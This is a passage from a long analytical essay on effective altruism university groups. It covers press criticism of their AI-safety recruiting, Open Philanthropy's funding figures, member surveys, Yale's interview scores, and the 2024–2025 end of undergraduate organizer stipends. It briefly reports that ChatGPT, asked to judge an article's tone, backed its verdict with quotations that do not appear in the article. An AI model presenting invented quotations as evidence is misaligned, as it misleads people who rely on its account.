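The article left out a second purpose of the split. Some members had told the organizers that Stanford's EA group sometimes seemed to be only about AI alignment, so the organizers moved the AI activities elsewhere partly to return the group to cause prioritization. Their account independently supports Banerjee's complaint, since they were at another university, wrote a year before him and had no quarrel with the movement. They had also begun to separate the two kinds of group before MacAskill proposed doing so for the whole movement.

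Mukobi warned that a group teaching students about powerful AI may end up supplying companies with people who make it more powerful, a danger that hardly features in the press criticism. He hoped close supervision would steer most members towards safety. He thought the result would still be good even if the group produced equal numbers of both kinds of researcher, because far fewer people worked on safety, so one more would make a bigger difference there. That conclusion depends on how much each additional researcher of either kind achieves, and he gave no figures.

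On 15 June 2023, about three weeks before the article came out, Mukobi added a note that the group had "diverged significantly" from some of its plans, without saying which ones. The post is good evidence of what the organizers intended in 2022 but weaker evidence of what they did over the following year.

### The money, and Open Philanthropy's reply

*Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023) summarized Tiku's article for the movement's forum and invited comments. Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied the next day. He appreciated that Tiku had let the foundation respond to a number of points before publication. He did not call any of her figures false, but he objected that they needed context.

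The largest figure came from Tiku, who wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent "nearly half a billion dollars" on a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. Gertler accepted this as the foundation's total AI spending over eight years, if its grants for effective altruism and existential risk are counted as partly about AI. But less than 5 percent had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, which is under $25 million, or about $3 million a year on average. A careful reader could tell that most of the money did not go to students, because Tiku listed think tanks, prizes and research funding in the same sentence. But the previous sentence was about philanthropists "recruiting an army of elite college students", so it would be easy to connect the two when reading quickly.

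Gertler did not list the grants behind his percentage. The University Organizer Fellowship's published total of about $6.8 million fits comfortably within it.

Tiku also wrote that undergraduate leaders received "as much as $80,000 a year". Gertler explained that this was a full-time rate, which a student might get by taking a gap year to organize in an expensive city. Most grants were much smaller. The fellowship's official terms support his account. The $14,500 that Tiku reported for health insurance was also slightly above the official figure, and only full-time organizers could get this funding.

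Tiku reported a maximum of $100,000 a year for group expenses. Gertler said that nearly all groups had far lower budgets and cited one American organizer's as typical. It totaled $7,500, with about $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat. The retreat was the largest item, at 40 percent of a budget that the funder itself chose as an example. The budget leaves out pay, and one part-time undergraduate's stipend could have cost as much as everything listed.

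Tiku's figures therefore stand as totals and upper limits, and Gertler did not dispute the $1.5 million for the Stanford initiative. But it would be wrong to infer that an ordinary student leader made $80,000 or that campuses received hundreds of millions of dollars. Gertler also did not deny the purpose Tiku described. He hoped students would become "tomorrow's researchers, governance experts, and advocates for safer systems".

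He did reject the charge, made by Gebru and others in the article, that AI safety distracts from harms such as biased algorithms. He argued that worrying about a large future rise in sea level does not distract anyone from today's storms, and that some safeguards could help with both kinds of AI harm. The comparison works for public debate, where two concerns can support each other, but less well for recruitment, because a student has only one career to choose and a few free evenings a week.

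### Was the article fair?

Forum readers disagreed about the article's tone. Nathan Young thought it was "within tolerance" and even fairly supportive. Jeff Kaufman placed it about 40 percent of the way from unsupportive to supportive, and thought it was mostly meant to promote controversy. He noted that Tiku presented Edwards as a trusted expert and then called the students' concern "purely hypothetical", although autonomous weapons wiping out humanity would also be hypothetical. Kaufman's point is fair about extinction, but Edwards's list also included surveillance and misinformation, which were not hypothetical in 2023.

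Kaufman's stronger example was Tiku's treatment of Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives. Tiku cited his 2016 blog post on why the foundation would prioritize AI risk, and mentioned that his wife and brother-in-law had co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Kaufman pointed out that Karnofsky wrote the post before those conflicts of interest existed. Kaufman also thought that Bostrom's old message had little to do with the story, though it had changed which books the Stanford group gave away. But he credited Tiku with a positive ending, in which Luby takes the risk seriously and Stanford plans an official course on alignment.

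Another reader asked ChatGPT to judge the article's tone, and it described the article as sceptical of effective altruism and mixed about AI safety. This verdict is unreliable because ChatGPT supported it partly with quotations, such as "extremely improbable scenario", that do not appear in the reprinted article.

The headline, "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse", was the weakest part of Tiku's article. Tiku described a student group, a research initiative, one first-year class, and two professors who disagreed about how serious the risk was, so Stanford as a whole was hardly fixated. Lizka remarked that journalists do not usually choose their headlines. Another commenter, Linch, replied that this was a distraction, because readers who complain about a bad headline do not care which employee wrote it.

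### Edwards on peer review

Edwards's main criticism was about scholarship. Members of the Stanford reading groups could spend hours on the latest alignment papers, many of which were discussed on the movement's forums. He noticed that the forums worked like peer review, with authors revising their text after readers commented. He found the writing very readable but thought it avoided proper checking by experts. He called it "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

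Open comments are quick and public, and a hundred readers may catch a mistake that two referees miss. But most people who comment on a forum about AI risk agree that the risk is serious, so they may correct the details of an argument without questioning its premise. A first-year student would also have trouble telling which commenters knew the subject.

Expertise in AI also exists outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT, since training a language model then took only a handful of processors, but OpenAI made it in 2018. The same article suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. The Stanford group was still open to some academic judgment,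 as Mukobi wanted members to publish at mainstream machine learning conferences, partly to raise the group's standing.

Edwards doubted that AI could seize enough computers to end humanity, and told Tiku that too many people would remain involved for the next 20 or 30 years. He still considered climate change the bigger threat. But he had come to believe there should be room to think about AI safety because of ChatGPT and the rapid release of other AI models. He said a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in "a regular Stanford class".

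### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Ahmed was a researcher at Princeton when she spoke to Tiku. She later told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her colleagues chose the subject in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into an already close and well-connected community. She wanted to know how outsiders came to join. Some wanted funding, and computer science professors took grants that freed them from a term's teaching without asking what the donor hoped to achieve. Others told her they disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but really liked the community. Banerjee had described the same attraction at Columbia.

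The resulting paper, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. Ahmed and her colleagues argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a community with clear shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions, and argued that recruiting people and producing ideas strengthen each other.

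The paper opens by presenting student groups as a way into this community. It describes a hypothetical computer science undergraduate who joins a student organization, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student decides to work on the risks of AI, takes a job at a company building language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Eventually the student realizes that the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments. The authors say that the story is close to a real path.

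Members of the Stanford group read and posted on the forums, and Tiku reported that students in such reading groups adjusted their "P(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that advanced AI ends badly. Mukobi planned to refer members to published career guides and to publicize any who won thousands of dollars in research prizes, expecting the publicity to make the group more respectable and so attract more students.

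A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes the study as an ethnography, or close observation of a community's habits. According to its summary, Ahmed and her colleagues traced the community's influence to close networks and shared jargon, noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike. These are plausible effects of the practices that Hawking and Banerjee described. But many academic fields also have close networks and jargon, and Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in any depth, so the study does not show whether AI safety is unusually closed.

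The study is also weak evidence about recruitment. None of the four areas it covers is a student group, and the only student it describes in detail is imaginary. In the interview with Hendrix, Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, credited the paper with exposing a well-funded "funnel" that draws scientists and policy specialists into a narrow ideology. Mukobi had used the same word for a reading group that he expected many students to leave.

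How the authors defined the community also matters, because researchers who define a community by a shared worry will naturally find that its members share it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the authors' statement that people in the field generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events", and treats it as one of several definitions that leave out more ordinary harms.

The special issue's other editor, Jenna Burrell, looked for papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called the process supportive and said that earlier reviewers had objected to papers for being too negative or for generalizing about people. He believed those reviewers were protecting their own field, and he may have been right. But authors who share a critical view of the AI industry are no better placed to challenge one another's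 assumptions than commenters on an AI safety forum.

Ahmed also told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a link to effective altruism or not to mention it. She named no examples in the interview, but the Stanford plan is one. She proposed the kind of disclosure that people expect when a tobacco company pays for research. A student organizer could easily do this by saying in the first email who funds the group and which movement it came from, so that recipients can decide whether they mind.

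### A first meeting at Penn in 2026

Student journalists can sit in on meetings that national reporters and academics rarely see. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature in the University of Pennsylvania student publication 34th Street Magazine, opens at the first general meeting of the university's revived effective altruism club. In many respects the meeting was like any other club's, with cheap pizzas by the door, students talking about their career plans, and the president, Hazem Hassan, struggling with his slides.

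Hassan was due to graduate in 2029, so he was probably in his first year. Hawking had worried in 2022 about first- and second-year students leading groups soon after discovering the ideas. A club that has lapsed and restarted has fewer older members to advise such leaders. The magazine's subtitle was about students who want to rescue humanity from artificial intelligence, although the club's name still referred to the broader subject.

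## Surveys and programme data: what can be measured about these groups

Some of the complaints concern facts that a researcher could check. Hawking suspected that student groups drove careful sceptics away, and Banerjee thought that a few weeks in a group moved students towards AI safety. Whether a scripted conversation treats a newcomer fairly is a moral question, and a survey could at most measure how many newcomers mind. Effective altruists survey one another often, but most of the data come from people who joined and stayed.

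### What students at New York University knew

One survey did reach ordinary students. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* reports a survey of New York University (NYU) students conducted on 25 and 26 April 2022, shortly before Hawking posted his essay. The researchers analysed 938 responses after discarding 107 from students who failed an attention check or rushed. They advertised it only as a student values survey and paid participants $20, so students had a reason to answer even if the subject didn't interest them.

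About 41 percent said they had heard of effective altruism. The researchers then asked everyone who had answered "yes" or "not sure" to explain it, and only 7.4 percent of the whole sample clearly could. One student defined altruism as selflessness and added that it was "seen a lot in animals". Nearly 15 percent called themselves members of the effective altruism community, but only eight people described taking part in the NYU group or its fellowship. A campus survey that only asks students whether they know of the movement will therefore greatly overstate how many do.

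Later in the survey, everyone read a one-page introduction to the ideas and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Of the about 69 students who already knew what effective altruism was, 52 (75 percent) scored above the midpoint and 8 scored below it.

The page that respondents read covered helping as many individuals as possible, counting everyone roughly equally and using evidence. It didn't mention stalls, scripts or contact databases, so their apparently favourable answers may not reflect how they viewed the groups' recruiting. Hawking's friend who liked the introductory talk but never joined would have counted among the 52. A student who knew only that people called the movement a cult would probably have failed the definition test and been left out of the 69. The researchers wrote that they had not designed the survey to find out whether outreach put people off, and that they hoped someone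 else would study this.

Knowing about the movement was also only weakly related to agreement, with a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

One reader calculated that, by a much stricter standard, only 17.6 percent of the students who knew of effective altruism were in favour of it. The standard required a score of at least 5 out of 7 on agreement, on interest in learning more, and on two scales measuring concern for distant others and for effectiveness. Eighty-three students met it, 12 of whom already knew of the movement. The researchers used this standard to estimate that about 3,800 NYU students would be very sympathetic to effective altruism but had not heard of it. They acknowledged that the measures could miss some critically minded people who need longer to come round and might be especially valuable. Hawking's sceptical Alice, for example, might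 well have counted as unsympathetic.

The survey also gives some idea of what students think about AI before a group has had much chance to influence them. After reading short texts about effective altruism and existential risk, students rated their interest in seven kinds of career. Reducing extreme poverty ranked highest and reducing risk from AI ranked lowest. On average, they rated the plausibility of the argument for AI safety at 3.9, just below the midpoint, and those who already knew of effective altruism did not find it more convincing. Very few of them had taken the fellowship, so this cannot show how a fellowship affects a person's views.

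One reason for caution is that two thirds of the students came through referral links from other participants, and 13 percent thought an effective altruist had told them about the survey. Excluding that 13 percent barely changed the share who knew of the movement, which fell to 7.1 percent. The larger problem is that people readily agree with something they have just read. About 63 percent said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, which the researchers called "completely implausible". The researchers gave a newsletter link to the 27 percent who said they would like one, but only 2.3 percent of the whole sample clicked it, and CEA counted two new subscribers with NYU addresses.

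Emma Abele of the Global Challenges Project had surveyed about 100 people in person on each of several campuses. At Stanford, 17 percent were familiar with effective altruism, compared with 13 percent at the London School of Economics and 3 percent at Columbia, where Banerjee ran the group. With a sample this small, the true figure for Columbia could easily be anywhere from 1 to 8 percent. Even so, a bad reputation cannot have kept most Columbia students away, because most had never heard of the movement, though it could still have reached many of the few who were likely to join.

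### What members say about their groups

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, regularly surveys people in the effective altruism movement. In its *EA Survey 2020*, 25.6 percent of respondents named EA groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website and the charity evaluator GiveWell all ranked higher. Asked what had harmed their involvement, 57.5 percent chose none of the listed influences. Personal contacts were again the influence chosen most often, at 13.2 percent, probably because more people had been exposed to them.

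Groups seem to have become more important since then. *EA Survey 2022: How People Get Involved in EA* reports that local and university groups had become a more common place for people to first hear of the movement. By 2024, about 40 percent of highly engaged respondents said a group had been important in getting them involved, compared with 19 percent of less engaged ones. Groups may make people more committed, but committed people are also more likely to look for a group. The figures also include both city and student groups. *EA Survey 2020: Engagement* reports that people who got involved at about 20 were the most engaged. This fits the movement's focus on students, but it doesn't account for 20-year-olds who tried a group and left.

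The surveys are prone to survivorship bias because they are less likely to reach students who left. A student who found the first session pushy and never came back is unlikely to answer a survey about the movement two years later.

Open Philanthropy's research has the same gap. Its 2020 survey, which Rose (2021) described in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, covered a selection of people who were doing longtermist work or were interested in it. It had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's EA Survey but asked for much more detail, including life stories. Rose explained that the team had chosen people who were likely to have been influenced by something fairly recently.

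In her slides for *Rekindling the Fire*, McCurdy cited a later Open Philanthropy survey that had not been released. She said university groups came up more often than any other community-building effort, but did not give the sample or the questions. Banerjee wanted the funder to consult its exit survey for organizers about pay. That survey could help show whether stipends led organizers to work more, but organizers know only second-hand why newcomers left.

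### Do members move to AI, or do the others leave?

Highly engaged members favour longtermist causes, which include AI safety. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that 47 percent of highly engaged respondents gave their highest priority only to a longtermist cause, and 13 percent only to a near-term one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26 and 31 percent. But highly engaged members' priorities are less uniform than Banerjee's account of Columbia suggests. When the 2024 survey asked respondents to divide the movement's resources, the highly engaged gave longtermist causes about 39 percent on average, and the less engaged about 30 percent.

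These differences could arise because students who already agreed were more likely to stay, or because students changed their minds. Suppose 100 students start a course and 20 of them already think AI safety matters most. If 16 of those 20 stay and 24 of the other 80 do, the group has 40 members, and 40 percent of them favour AI safety, although nobody has changed their mind. Now suppose instead that half of the 20 and half of the 80 stay. The group has 50 members, 10 of whom favoured AI safety from the start. If 10 more come to agree with them, the share is again 40 percent, so a survey of the remaining members would give the same result in both cases.

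In the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42 percent of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining, and 54 percent of those, or about 23 percent of everyone who answered, had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Changes of mind were therefore common, but the survey does not show whether a retreat, a book or several years of thought caused them.

Other results suggest that people with different priorities leave at different rates. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* compared how highly each person rated longtermist and near-term causes. Those who leaned towards longtermism were more satisfied with the community (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to be involved in three years (0.29). Both relationships held after adjusting for how engaged people were. These results fit Banerjee's suggestion that students who dismissed longtermism might conclude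 that the group had no place for them. But the correlations are modest, they cover people of all ages, and the survey measured whether people expected to stay, not whether they did. As Sleegers and Moss noted, the least satisfied may already have left without taking the survey, in which case the true relationship could be stronger or weaker.

### Reasons for dissatisfaction

Rethink Priorities asked more directly about complaints in December 2023 and January 2024, a few months after Banerjee's post. Its survey, reported in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024), had 398 respondents, of whom 304 gave written reasons for being dissatisfied. The researchers sorted the answers by subject, and one answer could fall under several headings.

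Among those who gave reasons, 22 percent described the movement's choice of causes as a very important reason, and 16 percent cited too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. These two groups overlap heavily, so the percentages cannot be added. The figures were 20 percent for leadership, 19 percent for diversity and inclusion, and 18 percent for scandals, with 13 percent for FTX alone. Complaints about groupthink, overconfidence and excessive deference were also common enough for the researchers to give them their own category.

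Among the 304 people who still cared enough to answer, 16 percent, or about 49, shared Banerjee's complaint about AI, making it roughly as common as anger about FTX. The researchers did not separate student groups from the rest of the movement, so some of the 49 may have been thinking of grants or conferences. The researchers also warned against applying the percentages to the whole community, since they cover only people who had explained a dissatisfaction.

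How the survey recruited respondents probably skewed the answers in both directions. Some respondents came through an email to people who had taken an earlier survey, and others mostly through an announcement on the forum. The second group was less satisfied and mentioned most complaints more often. But anyone who had stopped reading the forum and never signed up for emails would have missed the survey.

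### Yale's interview scores

Hawking assumed that an organizer could tell which newcomers were likely to become committed and would spend time on them. Yale's group had tested a similar assumption. It interviewed applicants for its introductory fellowship, scored them from 1 to 5 on six criteria and admitted those with the highest totals, until the organizers noticed that a few people who had barely got in were becoming extremely involved.

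McCurdy and Woodside, in *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive of Eventual Engagement*, compared fellows' application scores with what they did afterwards. They ranked engagement from becoming the group's president, through helping to teach the course and attending events, down to dropping out and never returning.

| Fellowship | People interviewed | Correlation of score with engagement | 95% confidence interval |
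|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The correlations are all close to zero or slightly negative, but each cohort had at most 17 fellows, and the intervals are wide enough to include a strong relationship. Commenters also objected that the analysis covered only the people Yale had admitted, who had mostly scored well. One compared this to professional basketball, where height has little to do with salary even though teams are right to look for tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that the objection applied less to the spring terms, when they had admitted most of the people they interviewed.

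They decided that the interviews weren't worth the time, and tentatively advised other groups to be less selective. That was reasonable for a busy student group, but it is a weaker test of Hawking's argument, because an organizer who has watched someone in discussion for three weeks knows much more than an interviewer does. The engagement ranking also has the fault he criticized in counts of highly engaged EAs. A student who took the course, thought hard about it and went on to do useful work elsewhere would rank near the bottom.

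### Course completions and organizer numbers

In February 2024, Leong's *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* asked the forum for evidence. James Herbert offered a data point from the Netherlands. The number of people who complete an introductory course each year is hard to interpret.

If fewer students finished a course in 2023 than in 2022, the collapse of FTX in November 2022 would be only one possible cause. Banerjee's post appeared in August 2023, too late to affect courses that spring, but Hawking's essay was already a year old by then, and the word "cult" had been in circulation for longer. New AI safety groups may also have attracted some students who would otherwise have taken the EA course. Organizers also changed how they promoted EA. In the survey by Moss and colleagues, 31 percent of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects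 or ideas, and 15 percent had temporarily stopped promoting it. Organizers who advertise less will get fewer students, even if nobody on campus has read the news or the forum.

Yearly totals cannot show whether a fall was caused by a scandal or by courses that alienated sceptics, or even whether there were fewer courses, fewer applicants or more dropouts. Data on applications and weekly attendance would help, because a scandal should mainly reduce applications, while a course that alienates sceptics should lose them after they start. This distinction is imperfect because news of a scandal might also lead participants who were already unsure to leave.

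CEA's data cover organizers. In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team been Up to?*, the CEA Groups Team (2024) reported that 189 organizers from 34 countries took part in its mentoring programme that year. The programme accepted 63 groups in the spring and 66 in the autumn. Between August 2023 and June 2024, CEA also gave 52 groups $122,077 for expenses, or about $2,350 each. The 37 organizers at its January retreat rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.9 on average. They had all applied to come and already ran groups, so the rating doesn't show how a first-year student would feel at a retreat among confident strangers.

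### A better test

To learn whom the groups lose, a researcher would have to start with everyone who comes to the first session. Before the organizer speaks, each newcomer would say which problem they think is most pressing and how sure they are, and give the best argument against their choice. The researcher would ask again at the end of the course and a year later, and would pay for answers from people who had left, as the NYU researchers paid their students. Hawking wanted the groups to question their former participants, but those participants would probably be franker with an outsider. The organizers should not see the answers, because they could use them to pick out promising recruits.

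The question about opposing arguments would test the claim that groups lose their most critical newcomers. Markers could grade the answers newcomers gave on the first day without knowing who had stayed. If those who later left had given better answers than those who stayed, that would support Hawking's suspicion. Equally good answers would leave little basis for this criticism of the group, however many people had left.

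The researcher could test whether the course itself moves people towards AI by randomly assigning discussion groups to different versions. Everyone would read the same material, but half would reach the weeks on existential risk early and half at the end. The researcher would record who left after each week and count all students, including dropouts, under the version they started, because otherwise the comparison would again cover only those who finished. A second experiment could vary how many weeks the course spent on AI.

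This would need more students than one campus has. Suppose 20 percent of students on one version and 35 percent on the other end up naming AI safety. The researcher would need about 140 students on each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, if students answered independently. But students in the same discussion group influence one another. With groups of six and a modest correlation of 0.1 between members' answers, the study would need about 210 students on each version, or 70 discussion groups in all. The 66 groups in CEA's autumn 2024 programme could run that many in one term if a few ran two discussion groups and the rest ran one.

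Researchers could use a lottery to measure the effect of taking a course at all. When Yale had too many applicants, it guaranteed some of them a place in a later cohort. If it had chosen by lottery who waited, the two groups would have been alike on average, and researchers could have compared their views just before the second cohort began.

Organizers who know that someone is studying them may behave better than usual, so the results would probably make the groups look somewhat better than they are. These designs would also miss students who walked past the stall. To include them, a researcher would need another campus survey like the one at NYU, with added questions about whether students had met the group and what they thought of it. One reader of the NYU results suggested including an invented movement, such as "rational globalism", to see how many students would claim to have heard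 of that too.

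## Changes to the funding of student organizers since 2022

Funders changed how they supported student groups without waiting for such experiments. CEA was the first. In late 2023 it merged its accelerator programme for new groups into its other mentoring programme and suspended the stipends it had guaranteed to organizers of new EA groups. The CEA Groups Team later called this a difficult decision and said it had believed the money could do more good elsewhere. CEA still paid for group expenses such as snacks and books.

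Open Philanthropy continued to pay undergraduates for another year. It then announced two changes in less than eight months.

| Date of application | Where EA groups applied | Where AI safety groups applied | Pay for undergraduates | Pay for graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to December 2024 | Open Philanthropy, or CEA for expenses | Open Philanthropy | Yes | Yes |
| January to July 2025 | CEA | Open Philanthropy | No | Yes, outside EA groups |
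| From 22 July 2025 | CEA | Kairos | No | For some AI safety organizers |

### Why Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates

Rose announced the first change on 10 December 2024. From January, Open Philanthropy would send EA groups to CEA for all their funding. It would still cover AI safety groups' expenses, but undergraduates running either kind of group could no longer apply for a stipend. Those who applied by 31 December could still receive one, generally until the end of the academic year.

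Rose said the main reason for the move to CEA was staff time. Funding student groups well took an unusual amount of energy, and his team now made grants in more areas than in 2022. CEA already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew more about their groups. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the programme but was not set up to be an excellent one. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also wanted to focus on fewer things, though Rose said it had not made the decision to move the programme and was not withdrawing from EA student groups.

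Rose found the decision about stipends harder. Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded, and on average they said that pay made them more motivated and effective and led them to work more hours. A few could not have organized without it. But organizers also said that other students often viewed the stipends mildly to moderately negatively, or that they themselves avoided the subject for fear of that reaction. Their own opinions of stipends were mixed. Rose added that student groups in other fields seldom paid undergraduates for part-time organizing.

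Rose concluded that organizers should spend their "weirdness points" wisely. The phrase refers to the idea that people will accept only so much strangeness from one person, who should therefore save it for what matters most. In his view, students who already had to explain unusual ideas about charity or AI should not have to defend their pay as well. He cited an earlier forum post by George Rosenfeld, who had found that he often spent his first conversations about effective altruism defending how the movement used its money. Rose still thought food, events and retreats were worth funding, even where other clubs did without them.

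Banerjee had also called the pay weird and expected bad publicity. Rose's survey supports a milder version of that concern. Banerjee thought pay had very little effect on organizers' work, but most respondents disagreed, at least on average. He had proposed keeping stipends at a much lower rate if Open Philanthropy's own survey showed that they helped somewhat. Open Philanthropy found that they did help, but ended them because of how they looked.

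This also reversed the position Bergal took in 2022, when she wrote that she would rather explain an unusual decision than avoid it for fear of disapproval. Rose did not publish the survey's questions or figures. The survey asked organizers what other students thought instead of asking those students directly, and organizers who are embarrassed about being paid may overestimate how much others mind.

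Rose did not mention the more serious objections to pay, which are that it could attract insincere organizers or gradually change what sincere ones believed. Ending the stipends would reduce both risks.

### Was it wasteful to look frugal?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He argued that if stipends were among the best uses of the money, giving them up to seem frugal was wasteful. In his view, an organizer could previously have said that the funder paid people because it was cost-effective, but would now have to explain that the club's principles supported paying people and the funder had dropped the idea because outsiders found it strange. He thought people respected consistent principles more than a carefully managed reputation.

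Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy presumably believed the change did more good once it counted the effect on reputation, so it had not compromised its principles.

Another commenter, David T, questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective. An organizer's main job is to interest other students in altruism, and being paid could make that harder. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a stipend leads an organizer to work 50 percent more hours but puts off a fifth of the students who would have joined. The group would still gain 20 percent more members than it would without the stipend. But if the group's expenses are $2,350 and the stipend is $6,300, the funder's total cost rises to about 3.7 times what it was. That could still be worthwhile if each member is very valuable, as Open Philanthropy had long believed. Habryka recalled its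 staff telling him that student groups outperformed most of its other grants by a wide margin.

### The exception for graduate students

On 21 January 2025, six weeks after the announcement, Rose edited it to say that Open Philanthropy would still pay graduate students who organized groups outside effective altruism. He said it had been an oversight not to distinguish them from undergraduates earlier. He wrote that paying graduate students for their time was less unusual and that, on average, they gave up more by organizing.

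The first reason follows from his concern about appearances, since universities commonly pay graduate students to teach and do research. The second is unrelated to appearances and also applies to some undergraduates, since any student who gives up a paid job to run a group loses those wages. Banerjee had wanted to divide organizers by financial need, which would have identified such students more directly.

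Open Philanthropy also asked for smaller budgets than before. On its page for the first half of 2025, it described $2,000 to $10,000 a year as a common request for group expenses, compared with an earlier range that went up to $40,000. It acknowledged that some larger groups needed more.

### What CEA offered EA groups

On the day of Rose's announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) told organizers that it would cover their expenses but would not pay part-time organizers for the time being. It had already taken over the pay of two full-time organizers that summer. CEA thought paying part-time organizers could be valuable, especially alongside mentoring, but it recognized the drawbacks Rose had described and lacked the staff to set up a system. It promised to study the question and hoped to publish more by the following summer.

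One reader asked whether organizers who needed a part-time salary should try the EA Infrastructure Fund in the meantime. CEA had not yet coordinated with the fund and advised those organizers to apply to Open Philanthropy before the deadline.

CEA's existing grants were small, averaging about $2,350 a group in the period to June 2024. From July to late October, CEA gave another $41,163 to 23 groups, or about $1,790 each.

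The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also controlled spending more closely. Open Philanthropy had not tied its expense grants to particular purchases, whereas CEA's *Group Support Grants* sets out what groups can buy and for how much. Groups can spend up to $5 a person on snacks at each event and up to $150 a person on a two-night retreat, though CEA is more reluctant to fund retreats than other expenses. The default total is $400 to $1,500 a year for a small group and $4,500 to $9,000 for a large one. All these amounts vary with the local cost of living.

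At least one organizer in each group must pass a 20 to 25 minute interview about effective altruism and how to run a group. About three quarters of active lead organizers have passed. Groups must also report their spending halfway through the grant and at the end. These checks partly address the concern that young organizers received large sums with little supervision. But the grants still pay for food at stalls and for the EA books that had put some people off.

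The Centre for Effective Altruism announced that it could pay no grants between 1 June and 31 July 2025, while it was becoming independent of Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it. It expected the pause to affect mainly universities whose terms began around then, in countries such as Australia, Brazil and South Africa. Groups could not easily turn to the EA Infrastructure Fund instead, because it also belonged to Effective Ventures and had to pause its payments.

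Payments resumed on 11 August. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Apply now Group Support Grants are back* says that too few groups had applied in the past.

### Students who have to earn money

An organizer who ran a university group alone objected that CEA's new rules could make organizing "available only to financially privileged students". The organizer had no money problems but had expected to need a job eventually, and could not have combined one with a degree and running the group. A stipend from Open Philanthropy had allowed them to set up the group and concentrate on it.

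One commenter guessed that few of the organizers who applied for stipends did so mainly because they were short of money. Another replied that students could need paid work without being in financial difficulty. In a survey of 10,000 British students, 56 percent of full-time undergraduates had jobs, for an average of 14.5 hours a week, and three quarters of those who worked did so to meet their living costs. The second commenter also found that 43 percent of full-time students in the United States had jobs. Most organizers on the fellowship worked 15 hours a week or less, so for many of them the group could have taken about as much time as an ordinary student job.

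The same commenter noted that students often serve on club committees without pay. But they usually give two to five hours a week, and they rarely run the club alone. A group could therefore manage without stipends if several people shared the work. This would be hardest for a new group, which may have only one organizer.

Joris Pijpers, who led CEA's university groups team, replied that the organizer was basically right and that stipends probably did decide whether some people could organize. He wanted to find out how many. Under Rose's post, a commenter named Jason argued that running a group helps people get jobs in a competitive field, so unpaid organizing favors students whose families can support them. He therefore wanted an exception for students in need.

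The groups did not shrink overall in the year that undergraduate stipends ended. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that about 700 people completed introductory fellowships in 2025 at groups with CEA's standard support, up from about 650 in 2024. At the universities where CEA was testing more intensive support, the number rose from 113 to 235. These totals are a weak test of the objection because CEA was supporting more groups than before, and some organizers probably still had Open Philanthropy stipends until the summer. They also do not show whether poorer students had stopped organizing.

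### AI safety groups move to Kairos

On 22 July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had previously seen no clear candidate to take over the work, and that organizers had benefited from more active support than it could provide. It had already given Kairos $886,285 for advice, workshops, residencies and mentoring.

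The closure left it unclear where some other clubs could apply for funding. In December, a reader had asked what would happen to university forecasting, biosecurity and rationality clubs, and CEA replied that, as far as it understood, they could still apply to Open Philanthropy. Now Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* directs EA groups to CEA, AI safety groups to Kairos, and organizations with full-time staff to a general application form. It lists no option for a forecasting club run by students in their spare time.

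Kairos combined money and mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) offered each group $500 at first and more after its organizers had drawn up a budget with their mentors. The money covered expenses such as meals, rooms and merchandise. Selected graduate students could also receive a stipend. Covarrubias and Topaz expected to fund groups at about the level Open Philanthropy had, and to use a broadly similar standard for accepting people.

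Most organizers would no longer receive money in their own bank accounts. Instead, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles money for groups without their own legal entity, would give them a card with a spending limit. This makes it easier to see what a group has bought and simplifies the organizers' taxes.

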